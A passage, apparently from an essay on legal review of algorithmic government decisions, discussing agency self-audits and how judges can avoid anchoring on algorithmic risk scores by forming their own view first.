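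This would reward agencies for finding their own mistakes, which ordinary deference to experts does not. It would work badly if agencies could choose easy tests or if the audited version was no longer in use. An audit also can't settle whether the system was right about a particular person.

The order in which a reviewer reads the file matters as much as the legal standard. Darapaneni and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who saw an algorithm's risk score anchored on it and made no better decisions than people who did not see it. They recommend asking people for their own judgement before showing them the recommendation. An appeal judge can apply this by reading the claimant's evidence and noting a provisional view before she opens the memo. If the memo then changes her mind, she should tell the claimant which point changed it and let the claimant reply before she rules.
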